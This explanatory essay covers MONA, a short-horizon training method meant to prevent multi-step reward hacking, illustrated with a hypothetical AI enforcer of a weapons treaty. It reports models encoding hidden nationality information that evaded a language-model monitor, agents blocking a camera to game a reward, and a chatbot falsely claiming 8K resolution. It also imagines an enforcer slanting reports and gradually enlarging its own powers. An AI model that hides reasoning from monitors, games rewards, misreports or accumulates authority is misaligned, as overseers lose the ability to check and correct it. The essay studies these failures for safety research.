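The loan task is about hidden reasoning. The model reads an invented loan application, summarizes it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$ points. Another language model monitors the summaries and deducts points for any mention or hint of nationality.

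Ordinary RL produced a model that scored far above 0.4, although the monitor almost never deducted anything. To find the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The model's score fell sharply, so its summaries must have carried the nationality in a form the monitor missed. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. The researchers ran each method five times.

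In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality, but it still concealed it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this shaped what it learned. If so, dropping the penalty would not have made the summaries honest. Similarly, the designer of a treaty enforcer couldn't count on honest reports just because nobody had punished the enforcer for candour.

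Another check shows how one kind of reward hacking can develop into the other. Early in ordinary RL, the summaries worked nearly as well on an untrained copy of the model as on the model itself, so the reward hacking needed little cooperation between the two steps. Later, the model found a more effective version that depended on that cooperation.

The third setting is the grid on which an agent can block a camera with one box and then push both boxes into a hole. It lets the researchers study longer tasks, with up to 50 moves on a four-by-four board. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The researchers based the approval on the reward they really wanted, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for every further box. They computed the best policy for that reward and set the approval for each move to the total reward expected from following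 this policy from there on.

With this approval, MONA agents learned to push in a single box and leave the camera alone. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath, an independent researcher, calculated the rates from the team's released data. At the end of training, ordinary RL agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. For MONA agents, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

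Two variations on the grid help explain why. Farquhar and colleagues took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. It unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. Because this agent already knew the hack, MONA must do more than keep agents from stumbling on it. The short horizon kept agents from blocking the camera, but when the researchers removed the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to manage the task at all.

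In another experiment, the team had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one. They ended up bidding much as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers blame their training set-up, but the result also shows that ordinary RL doesn't always find the hack its designers fear.

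### Later tests

A judge usually won't be given the right answer, so Heath tried one that had to learn it. Two simple statistical models used example runs to estimate how likely each move was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the hack. The score was the difference between the two estimates. The best run with this judge appears below, next to the rates from the released data.

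| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, judge that knows the answer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned judge | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is not very reassuring because, as Heath points out, an agent that rarely pushes a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat at it. The training was also very short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. The low success rate could be due to the judge or the short training, and the experiment can't separate the two.

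*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives a better idea of what a flawed score does on other grids, though it did not test MONA. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models with RL in simple worlds that have two scores. The model earns the visible score, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In a boat race, the agent should complete laps, and it earns visible points by crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow. The two largest reached about 22 on the visible score and close to 0 on the hidden one, where completed laps would have earned about 50.

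A short horizon would not solve this by itself, because the boat gets the points for stepping onto the arrow immediately. A judge would have to notice that the boat is making no progress and mark the move down. Similarly, if a treaty enforcer got a point for every completed inspection, training it one step at a time would encourage it to inspect the same empty shed every morning.

Çağatan and Zhao also tried a training method that compares individual steps as well as whole runs, in a world with a forbidden shortcut that goes unpunished while the supervisor is away. The models still took the shortcut. They had found it early and never tried the safe route, so the method had no steps from that route to compare. Feedback on each step therefore offers no protection if it favours the wrong step.

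### From two steps to thirty years

Farquhar and colleagues' three experiments are good evidence that a multi-step hack can disappear when only the present score counts, but much weaker evidence about how well people can judge each step, because no person had to forecast anything. In the coding task, a language model checked whether each test was correct, which it could do by reading the problem. In the loan task, the monitor checked a summary for signs of nationality. In the grid task, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wished. The treaty's panel, by contrast, would have to predict whether a sanction will still be helping in thirty years.

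The researchers could also find out which system was better, because they had the held-back tests, had written the rule behind the loan data, and knew every possible position on the board. Without these, the model with the ten trivial tests would have looked more successful. A weapons ban has no held-back tests, so if two enforcers report different numbers of violations, the parties may be unable to tell whether one has better sensors or the other watches a more peaceful region.

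The people in these tasks also didn't respond to the system. A loan applicant in a data set doesn't rewrite the application after learning how the model decides, but governments will study the enforcer's habits and adapt to them. Thirty years of weekly actions is also about 1,560 steps, while the language-model tasks had two and the grid had at most fifty. MONA treats each step separately, so the number of steps matters less to the training than it would in ordinary RL, but it matters a great deal to the panel because its early decisions shape the situations it must judge later.

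The team would have liked more realistic tests. A reader of the blog post asked for tasks not chosen for being easy to hack, and one of the researchers replied that they had tried some, but that it was hard at the time to get any multi-step RL to work on language models. The core team had since moved on, and the researcher hoped that others would take up the work.

### What MONA leaves out and what it costs

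MONA does not protect against single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, for example, some MONA models wrote programs that simply listed each test with its expected answer, which takes no planning. This did not earn them more reward in the end because the reward included a penalty for long programs, which the researchers had to think of themselves.

MONA also does not rule out long-term plans. A system with a goal of its own might choose one action that commits it for years, such as a ten-year contract that makes its own sensors the treaty's only source of evidence. MONA gives the system no reason to do this, but if the panel approves the contract as a sensible way to save money, that one step puts the commitment in place.

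Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn a lower measured reward than ordinary RL, almost by definition, since ordinary RL maximizes the total reward and MONA doesn't. Whether anything of value is lost depends on how good the reward is. In the coding task, the model with the lower reward was better at programming. In the board game Go, the loss would be real because the rules define winning exactly. In its match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, to get such a move from MONA, because a human judge would have marked it down.

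The treaty enforcer would likewise pass up any inspection schedule that looks pointless, even if it would have worked. The treaty's parties might well accept that, since they couldn't tell such a schedule from one that looks pointless because it is designed to miss something.

### When to use it

In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA to train the systems of that time, because the systems were too weak and the stakes of their use too low to justify the loss of performance. Developers could still notice and patch reward hacking, so the researchers recommended better monitoring first. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, wrote in the comments on the blog post that there wasn't much serious reward hacking going on.

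This last premise did not hold for long. Çağatan and Zhao cite *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, a June 2025 report by METR, which evaluates AI models. The advice to patch first may still be right for a system whose mistakes are visible and do little harm, but it is harder to defend for systems that people can't easily check.

Google DeepMind has presented MONA as research. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Dragan, Shah and colleagues wrote that the work aims to keep any long-term planning by AI systems understandable to humans, and called it the first demonstration that short-term optimization has safety benefits in large language models. They mention it among their efforts to design systems that are easier to understand, but do not say that the company trains its Gemini models this way.

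Farquhar and colleagues allowed that, even in 2025, a developer might need MONA in special cases, if it cares a great deal about some safety property, can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures, and doesn't trust its monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In the loan task, ordinary RL had produced concealed reasoning in an already available language model. They concluded that developers who use a monitor's score as a reward should not train over the full horizon unless they can accept such concealment.

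A permanent weapons ban seems to be such a case. One hidden stockpile could undo the ban, the enforcer would help write the records people use to check its work, and a failure might go unnoticed for decades. The researchers say that MONA may be "necessary (but not sufficient)" for future systems whose reward hacking people can no longer reliably detect or patch. An enforcer trained this way would still need a panel that can tell the reliable sensors from the cheap ones.

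## Dividing decades of upkeep into steps that can be judged

The treaty enforcer's steps have so far been a week long, but MONA doesn't fix their length. The panel could score every message the enforcer sends, or a whole five-year inspection plan. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a step ends at a reward or at a response from the environment that the system could react to. A year of inspections is therefore one step if the enforcer commits to the whole plan in January and can't change it, but twelve steps if it can revise the plan every month after reading the results.

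### How large a step should be

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step that judges can still evaluate accurately. Each step should also be safely smaller than any that could do unacceptable harm on its own. They think long steps may be fine for a weak system, but a system far more capable than people might need very short ones, and how short is uncertain.

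In the earlier plan, the enforcer moved the sensors one week and cancelled the inspections the next. Training with weekly steps gives it no reason to combine the two moves, but with monthly steps both go into one proposal, and the enforcer is scored on the combination. The judges see the two moves together, which may help them spot the trick. But the enforcer now has a reason to make the combination look as attractive as it can.

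Steps can also be too small to judge. An email asking a factory for its floor plan could begin a good inspection or a pointless one, and a judge who sees only the email can't tell which. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, a reader imagined judges scoring an AI's use of a computer one basic action at a time. Shah replied that if this meant single clicks, each step should be much larger, perhaps a hundred clicks. Another commenter suggested that judges should give a lower score to a leap they can't follow, even if it is correct, and prefer several smaller steps that reach the same conclusion.

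Some actions can't be divided into steps that are both safe to take and possible to judge separately. A trade embargo makes sense only as a whole, and a whole embargo could start a war. The designer might divide it into reversible steps, such as freezing one ministry's accounts for thirty days. But a judge can't see the purpose of the freeze without knowing the plan behind it, and a judge who scores the freeze on the merits of that plan is judging the whole embargo.

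### Looking several steps ahead

A designer who finds one step too short can keep the steps small and let training count a few more of them. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. At step $i$, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,a_j)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[r^{A}(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

The instantaneous rewards of the next $M$ steps count, and the judge's approval at the end of that window stands in for everything later. Setting $M=1$ gives MONA, and a window as long as the whole job gives ordinary RL. (Farquhar and colleagues print slightly different limits; these match the way they count in their experiments.)

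A discount factor also shortens the horizon, but distant rewards still count a little. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.75$, a reward ten weeks away keeps about 6% of its value. With $M=4$, it doesn't count directly. The action in week 1 gets credit only for rewards up to week 4, but those rewards depend on how the enforcer behaves in week 4, which is shaped by rewards up to week 7. Farquhar and colleagues say this coupling is hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimizing over the full horizon.

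In the camera grid, the window $M$ ranged from 1 to the full 50 moves. With exact approval, agents blocked the camera more often as $M$ grew.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate a judge with poor foresight. One-step agents did the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer window to do it well as the errors grew. Even with large errors, the researchers could still find a window at which agents performed well without hacking. But when the typical error was 0.9, nearly the value of a box, MONA was worse at avoiding hacking than it was with no approval at all.

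In another version, the boxes were partly see-through, so the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the window could be before agents learned it. On larger boards, both the task and the hack needed longer windows, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

So a safe window has to be long enough for honest work but shorter than the easiest hack. In the invented example of the blinded record, the plan became worthwhile at three weeks, so the window could safely be no longer than two. The treaty's designer wouldn't know that number, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess. The results with noisy approval complicate this choice, because if the panel forecasts badly, the designer will be tempted to get useful work out of the enforcer by lengthening the window, which allows more hacks.

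Heath also tried a window of four steps in pilots with a learned judge, but the agents failed at the task too often for the results to show much about the best length.

A longer window doesn't guarantee more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a short decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the choice that looks better over two steps leads to a loss later. They also note that an agent can happen upon a hack that takes longer than its window if the preparatory steps earn reward within the window.

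### Fifty-two reasonable requests

Suppose that every week the enforcer asks for slightly more authority, such as access to another customs database or the right to enter another kind of building. Each request widens its powers by 2% and comes with a good reason, so the panel approves it. After a year, the enforcer's powers have grown to

$$1.02^{52} \approx 2.8$$

times what the treaty gave it. If each request had added 2% of the original powers, the figure would be about 2.0. The growth compounds because each request builds on the ones before it, and a second year would bring it to 7.8. Authority has no natural unit, so the 2% is only an illustration, but a panel that compares each request with last week's powers will always see a small change.

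The enforcer doesn't need to plan any of this, because training reinforces every request the panel likes. Heath describes a similar drift in computer security, where a defence system narrows its criteria for raising an alert, one defensible adjustment at a time, until new kinds of attack pass unnoticed.

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called such outcomes the tyranny of small decisions. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his reasoning that a hundred consumers may each make a small choice without being willing to vote for the combined result. *Tyranny of small decisions* (Odum, 1982) retells Kahn's example of Ithaca, New York, where most residents would have preferred to keep their passenger trains but ended the service by travelling by car, plane and bus. Unlike the people of Ithaca, the treaty's panel sees every request and could consider their combined effect.

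The average harm per step is no substitute for adding up the harm across steps. In recorded runs of AI agents, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, found that harm per action can stay within a limit while harm per run exceeds it, because many harmless actions dilute one harmful one. A running ledger of harm kept the average within budget, but under strict budgets it stopped the agents in almost every run.

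The panel could show on each request the total growth in the enforcer's powers so far, and deduct points for it. Suppose a typical request is worth 0.1 points more than doing without, and the panel deducts 0.2 points for every 100% by which the enforcer's powers would exceed the original. The first twenty requests would still be worth making. The twenty-first would bring the powers to 1.52 times the original, and the deduction of 0.103 points would outweigh the gain, so the enforcer would stop asking after about five months.

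However, a one-step system has no reason to save any of the allowance for later. It will use it up on the first twenty things that seem mildly useful, and the charge will then count against an important request that comes up in year three. To prevent this, the judges would have to lower their scores for early requests by the value of saving the allowance, which requires another long-range prediction.

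A fixed ceiling requires less judgment. If the treaty caps the enforcer's powers at 1.5 times the original, they can't grow past that through a series of increases, however well justified each one is. But if a new way of making the weapon appears and the enforcer needs more access to detect it, the states have to renegotiate the cap while someone may already be building the weapon. A ceiling on yearly growth is more flexible but much weaker. At 10% a year, it would allow the enforcer's powers to grow seventeenfold in thirty years.

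A total also leaves out the order of events. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes accumulated risk as a pattern over time that includes how earlier actions change later decisions. If the enforcer waits until week 52 to ask to write the panel's briefings, the judges have decided the other fifty-one requests on independent information. If it asks in week 1 and the panel agrees, it briefs the judges on all fifty-one, but the year's total is the same. Tools for measuring such patterns are at an early stage. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) defines the cumulative risk of individually benign actions but leaves measuring it to a later version.

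### When the best choice each time makes a worse policy

A panel that kept perfect totals and foresaw every consequence could still go wrong. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) consider a government that has a fixed, agreed aim and knows exactly what its actions will do. They show that it can do worse by picking the best action at each moment than by following a rule.

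Their example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. But once houses stand there, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build unless a law forbids it, and the government pays. If they had been sure that the government would not build levees, they would have lived elsewhere.

The reason shows up in a model with two periods. Let $S$ measure how well society does, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what people do in each period, and $p_2$ the government's policy in the second. A government that waits until the second period to choose $p_2$ takes $x_1$ as given. A government that could bind itself in advance would also count the term

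$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial p_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

The first factor is how much people's early behaviour depends on the policy they expect later. The bracket is the value of a change in that behaviour, both directly and through its effect on the second period. On the flood plain, this term covers the houses that people would not have built if they had expected no levees. By the time the government chooses its policy, the houses already exist, so it no longer includes the term in its calculation.

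Kydland and Prescott emphasize that the government considers the whole future at every decision, so myopia is not the cause. The government leaves out only the effect of its present choice on people's earlier actions, which depended on what they expected it to choose. A longer training horizon or a more far-sighted panel would not fix this.

Kydland and Prescott wrote about economic policy, and governments may calculate less carefully than their model assumes, so applying the argument to treaties is an inference. Suppose a state builds a secret weapons plant, gets caught and dismantles it. If the treaty's members now impose sanctions, they will lose 5 units in trade and undo nothing. Judges who score the sanctions by their foreseeable consequences in this case will prefer not to impose them. But if governments expect that, they have less reason to comply, and each violation does the members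 20 units of harm. If the state had been certain of sanctions, it might never have built the plant, and the members would have avoided both losses.

Promises raise the same problem. Kydland and Prescott point out that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to deny it a patent, but people would invent less if they didn't expect patents. A state might declare an old stockpile because the treaty offers an amnesty. A judge looking only forward could then find good reasons to punish the state anyway, and the next state with a stockpile would not declare it.

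Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that estimates how firms respond to a tax credit for investment, sets the credit accordingly, and repeats the process once the firms have adapted. In one case, the economy did better for the first two rounds and then deteriorated, ending up clearly worse than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, the swings grew with every round. These results come from an economic model with assumed parameters, but they are a warning to a panel that uses each case to revise its views of how states behave. If the panel reviewed its record after two rounds, it could easily mistake a failing method for a successful one.

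### What a reputation can replace

An experienced judge would object to leniency because letting one violator off encourages the next. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, work out how far this consideration can replace a binding rule. In their model, a central bank can gain by creating more inflation than people expect. If it does, people distrust it and expect high inflation in the next period. The bank therefore weighs its immediate gain against the next period's loss, which is multiplied by a discount factor $q$ between 0 and 1.

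In the treaty example, leniency saves 5 now. If it leads to one extra violation in the next period, the loss is $20q$. A panel that weights the next period at more than a quarter of its full value will therefore impose the sanctions.

Reputation doesn't fully replace the rule, though. In Barro and Gordon's basic model, the ideal rule is zero inflation, but the bank's fear of losing its reputation is too weak to sustain it. If $D$ is the inflation rate when the bank simply does what seems best each time, the lowest rate that reputation can sustain is

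$$D\,\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

This is about 5% of $D$ when $q=0.9$ and a third of $D$ when $q=0.5$. As $q$ approaches zero, the benefit of reputation disappears. By analogy, a panel that relied on its reputation might be able to keep a threat of moderate sanctions but not the harsher threat that would deter best.

The treaty helps here because it is open-ended. If everyone knew which period was the last, the bank would have no reputation to protect in it, so people would expect it to cheat then. It would therefore lose nothing by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier period. Barro and Gordon's model avoids this because it has no known final date. A panel whose members all leave on a known day might bring the problem back, unless they care about the reputation their successors inherit.

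One-step training sets the system's own $q$ to zero, so any concern for a reputation for firmness has to come from the panel's scores. The panel would have to predict what dozens of governments will conclude from one act of leniency, which seems harder than predicting how the sanctions would affect the violator.

Barro and Gordon also can't say how long distrust will last after a breach, because their model permits many answers. They note that people who can't tell a deliberate choice from an accident will sometimes withdraw their trust without cause. Other states may be unable to tell whether the enforcer forgave a violation or never noticed it.

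### Written rules or foreseen consequences

The panel could instead score whether an action follows the treaty's written rules. Suppose the treaty prescribes twelve months of sanctions for every concealed plant. The judges then have to establish whether the state concealed a plant, without having to predict what sanctions will do to the region over thirty years. Governments also know the penalty before they decide whether to build.

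Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Except in emergencies, they would make rules slow to change, for instance by delaying a new rule for two years. A rule can still respond to events. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article from the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, contrasts a rule that always prescribes the same thing, such as no flood relief, with one that sets out in advance different responses to different circumstances. The treaty could likewise prescribe longer sanctions for a larger plant.

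But drafters can't list what they haven't imagined. If someone finds a way to make the weapon with ordinary brewing equipment, an enforcer scored on compliance could inspect every item on the treaty's list, earn full marks and miss the weapon. A rule may also require sanctions in the one week when they would start a war. An emergency clause would let the panel make an exception, but the judges have to predict whether this is such a week, and a violator gains from making every week look like one. Barro and Gordon's model suggests that a policymaker can be somewhat lenient in emergencies if it is strict when strictness has few drawbacks. For the panel, that would mean punishing small violations in quiet years, even when punishing them hardly seems worth the trouble.

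Choosing rules also requires predicting their effects. Kydland and Prescott proposed using economic theory to do this, and they thought the theory of their time was too poor to support active management of the economy. The treaty's drafters would make one forecast for a whole class of cases and could look at how similar rules had worked elsewhere, which may be easier than making a new forecast every week. But they would know less about each case than the panel that faces it, and a mistake in the rule would recur in every case until someone amended it.

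Rules therefore make sense where people decide what to do based on how they expect the enforcer to respond, as with sanctions and amnesties, and for the upper limit on the enforcer's powers. The choice between two makes of sensor is better judged by its foreseen consequences, since no government decides whether to cheat based on which one the enforcer buys.

Inspections fit neither approach neatly, because a government that can predict them can hide things in time. Kydland and Prescott mention that in some games against other agents the best policy is a random one. Suppose the enforcer chooses five of a hundred sites to visit by lottery each week. One week the lottery picks five sheds that everyone believes are empty. Judges who score visits by their likely results give these a 3 and visits to suspicious sites an 8. Training on those scores teaches the enforcer to skip the sheds, so a violator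 can hide things in a building that looks like one. The panel could avoid this by scoring the design of the lottery as one large step and then checking only that each week's visits came from the draw.

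## Choosing what the judges' predictions may rest on

A judge who scores a sanction by its likely effect over thirty years could estimate that effect by thinking it through, consulting a market, running a simulation, or waiting to see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues sort these methods by outcome dependence, which is how much an approval score depends on the action's real or simulated results. They expect more outcome dependence to bring higher measured reward and less safety, because training can then find strategies that people struggle to understand. So far they support this ordering mostly by argument, and they leave it to others to test it in a realistic setting.

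### From the panel's own plan to a full replay

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The treaty enforcer's choice for the chemical plant shows how they differ. The enforcer can choose sensors that cover the whole site or a cheaper network with blind spots.

In the safest version, the judges work out how they would guard the plant and approve of a network only as far as it would help them do so. Their plan depends on seeing every lorry that leaves, so they score the full network highly. Suppose the enforcer instead proposes three cheap vibration sensors whose readings it can interpret but no inspector can. The judges give this proposal a low score, even if the sensors would work. The scores reflect only what the judges can already foresee, and the enforcer can gain only by making its proposal look good to them.

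This is probably too strict, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't have produced or carried out. The judges can instead estimate how useful an action is, assuming the enforcer will carry on with the job. The vibration sensors can now score well if the enforcer explains convincingly how it will read them. The panel benefits from the enforcer's skill, but the enforcer has more to gain from a persuasive explanation. Farquhar and colleagues expect this version to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

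A panel that lacks expertise can hand the forecast to a stronger predictor. It might commission a research team or open a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. During training, such a forecast can take far longer than a live decision would allow. The enforcer's plans then have to make sense to the predictor, but not necessarily to the panel. The panel has to worry about whether the predictor is forecasting what the panel cares about.

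The judges could also test the action in a detailed simulator. They take over after the enforcer's choice, run the plant's inspections themselves, and use their final score as the approval. They may discover consequences that nobody would have thought of. But if they send inspectors wherever an alarm goes off, they get fewer alarms, a cleaner record and a higher score with the network that has blind spots. They have then completed a reward hack without noticing, and the enforcer gains by choosing first moves that lead them into it.

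If the enforcer takes over in the simulator instead, it can also use tricks that no judge would find by chance. Its incentives are then close to those under ordinary RL, except that training can't reward it for exploiting anything the simulator leaves out. For example, the enforcer won't learn bribery if no simulated inspector can take a bribe. Farquhar and colleagues say that this gives up most of the benefits of MONA, and that a designer could just as well use ordinary RL in the simulator.

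At the far end, the panel installs the network in the real plant, lets the enforcer run it, and calculates the approval from the rewards that follow. This is ordinary RL, and it brings back all of RL's incentives. For the treaty, the panel would also have to wait thirty years for the first complete score.

### When a frozen model finishes the job

Farquhar and colleagues tested an outcome-dependent score in the loan task, where a model summarizes an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decides from the summary alone. To score each summary, a frozen model, which training does not change, read it and made a loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. This set-up looks safe because the model being trained gains nothing by arranging a code between its summaries and its own later decisions.

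It soon learned to exploit the frozen model instead. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the loan decisions changed too. The model had conveyed the nationality through the tone of its summaries. In the invented data, Welsh applicants should get a loan and English ones should not. One pair of summaries describes a woman who earns $61,468 a year, spends $61,113 and wants to borrow $5,000. If she is Welsh, the summary mentions a very low debt-to-income ratio. If she is English, it warns of an extremely low margin that needs careful consideration. A decision-maker can refuse her the loan based on the plain meaning of that warning, without a secret code.

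The short horizon failed because the designers made the reward for the first step depend on the result of the second. The summary affected the frozen model's decision, and that decision determined the reward, which was the approval. This restored the incentive to control a later state. In the main experiment, by contrast, the reward for a summary did not depend on the decision it led to.

Farquhar and colleagues call the result multi-step reward hacking, although elsewhere they describe a similar strategy as single-step because it needs no coordination between steps. Under either description, a one-step horizon did not prevent the hack. The experiment covers only one task, so it doesn't show how often such hacks would appear in other tasks.

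The treaty enforcer could learn to do the same thing if the panel scored its site reports by the compliance record that a fixed team of inspectors produced after reading them. It would describe troublesome factories in a reassuring tone, the inspectors would go elsewhere, and the record would stay clean. A judge who scored only the report, and not the later record, would have no reason to reward the tone.

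### Markets that know more than the panel

In a January 2025 blog post, Farquhar and colleagues included prediction markets among the permitted sources of approval, along with large forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research. A market fits their rule that approval must not depend on an action's real consequences, because traders make their forecasts before anyone takes the action. One reader objected that traders might correctly guess that a step will lead to whatever counts as a good outcome, even if nobody understands how. One of the researchers agreed that, with a market, it's no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the strategy.

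Three months later, the team warned that a judge must not consult a highly accurate simulator of the future, such as a prediction market, and then rate the outcome it shows. That would bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. The warning was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since the reply to the reader had already pointed to a similar warning in the paper. The paper still recommends prediction markets in one section and explains their danger in another.

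In the loan task, traders who bet on the model's final reward would study its summaries, notice the slanted tone, and bid up the slanted ones because they lead to correct decisions. They wouldn't have to tell anyone why, so the panel could see a high price, give high approval, and reward the hack without knowing about it.

In the extreme case, the predictor knows the best total reward obtainable after each action, written $v^{*}(s_{i+1})$. If the panel uses this as its approval, MONA picks the action that maximizes

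$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[v^{*}(s_{i+1})\right]$$

A perfectly trained ordinary RL agent maximizes the same quantity, so if the reward is flawed, both methods favour the same hacks. The causal diagram that Farquhar and colleagues use doesn't show this problem. The traders set the price before the outcome occurs, so the diagram has no arrow from the outcome to the approval. The enforcer has no incentive to control the future, but it still chooses the action that an agent with that incentive would choose.

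The treaty's designer therefore faces a dilemma. A panel that forecasts badly will approve sanctions that fail, but one that relies on a very accurate forecast of the compliance record will approve sensors with blind spots and may never learn why they scored so well. Heath describes a similar choice in automated science. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results recreates the pressure that leads to false discoveries, while one who only checks that experiments follow a preregistered plan may be too restrictive for the system to discover anything.

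The panel could ease the dilemma by having traders bet instead on how a second group of judges will rate the proposal after studying the full file for a month. Traders would profit from spotting an objection that those judges will accept, and a plan that nobody can explain to the judges would get a low price. Traders might find arguments that the panel had missed, but the market would add no foresight beyond what people can follow.

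### Paying forecasters before the outcome

A more practical problem with a market on whether the ban survives is that nobody can settle the bets for thirty years. Even over short periods, it's hard to give traders an incentive to forecast honestly when their prices determine what the panel does. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) explains that nobody can check a forecast about an action the panel didn't take.

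Suppose the market gives an embargo an 80% chance of preserving the ban, which is correct, and gives extra inspections 30%. One trader knows that the true figure for inspections is 70%. If the trader corrects only that price, the panel still chooses the embargo and cancels all bets on inspections, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes the embargo's price down to 65%, the panel chooses inspections, the worse option, and cancels the embargo bets. The trader can then expect a profit. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some such markets even a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can gain this way.

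The standard remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, so that traders always have a reason to price it honestly. If the panel chose the option with the worse forecast in 1% of its weekly decisions, it would do so about sixteen times in thirty years, and one of those decisions might start a war. Lowering the chance of choosing that option makes the payments more erratic and increases the worst-case losses.

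Wang and Pfeiffer propose paying forecasters to predict a proxy, meaning a fact the panel can check that correlates with how good the action is. For example, traders could bet on the contents of an unpublished audit. Their pay would no longer depend on the panel's decision, so the panel could always take the option that looks best. In simulations, software agents trained this way performed about as well as a statistical model that had all their information. But the judges would still have to decide what a good audit this year implies about the ban in thirty years.

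A self-resolving market dispenses with the outcome altogether. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, the market may close at random after any forecast, and most forecasters earn more the closer they came to the final one. The last forecaster has seen more information than the earlier ones, so that forecast stands in for the truth. If $p$ is the final forecast and $q$ an earlier one, the earlier forecaster's score is

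$$p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

With a final forecast of 70%, an earlier forecast of 70% scores −0.61, one of 50% scores −0.69, and one of 90% scores −0.76.

*Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such markets reward honesty only if all traders share the same beliefs before receiving any private information. Analysts from rival governments are unlikely to meet that condition. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, comparing a market that settles on its own price to a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a market that correctly predicted 75% of the time whether scientific results would replicate. The organisers settled the bets at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the replication results to settle the bets, so their success is no evidence that self-resolving markets work.

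### The case for showing judges the results

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that judges should see outcomes before scoring. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who rates shopping advice on the spot has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

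In their alternative, a simulated customer reads the advice and decides what to buy, a second simulation works out whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the judge then gives a rating. During training, a large language model played the customer, the judge and the world. The customer's benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

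The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

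The first row matters most for a treaty panel. People who judged on the spot could hardly tell the chatbots apart, although one chatbot left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can't influence a simulation that has no access to the conversation, even if the simulation is wrong. The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating a television's resolution, because the simulated television stays the same. In one set of training runs, even a crude simulator helped. The customer's benefit was −0.71 with immediate ratings, 0.18 with a large model as the simulator, and 0.12 with the chatbot's own small model as the simulator.

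Farquhar and colleagues reply that this addresses a single-step hack, telling people what they want to hear, but makes multi-step hacks more likely. They think that, for future superhuman systems, it will be safer to keep outcomes out of the score and improve the judges in other ways, such as with help from AI advisers.

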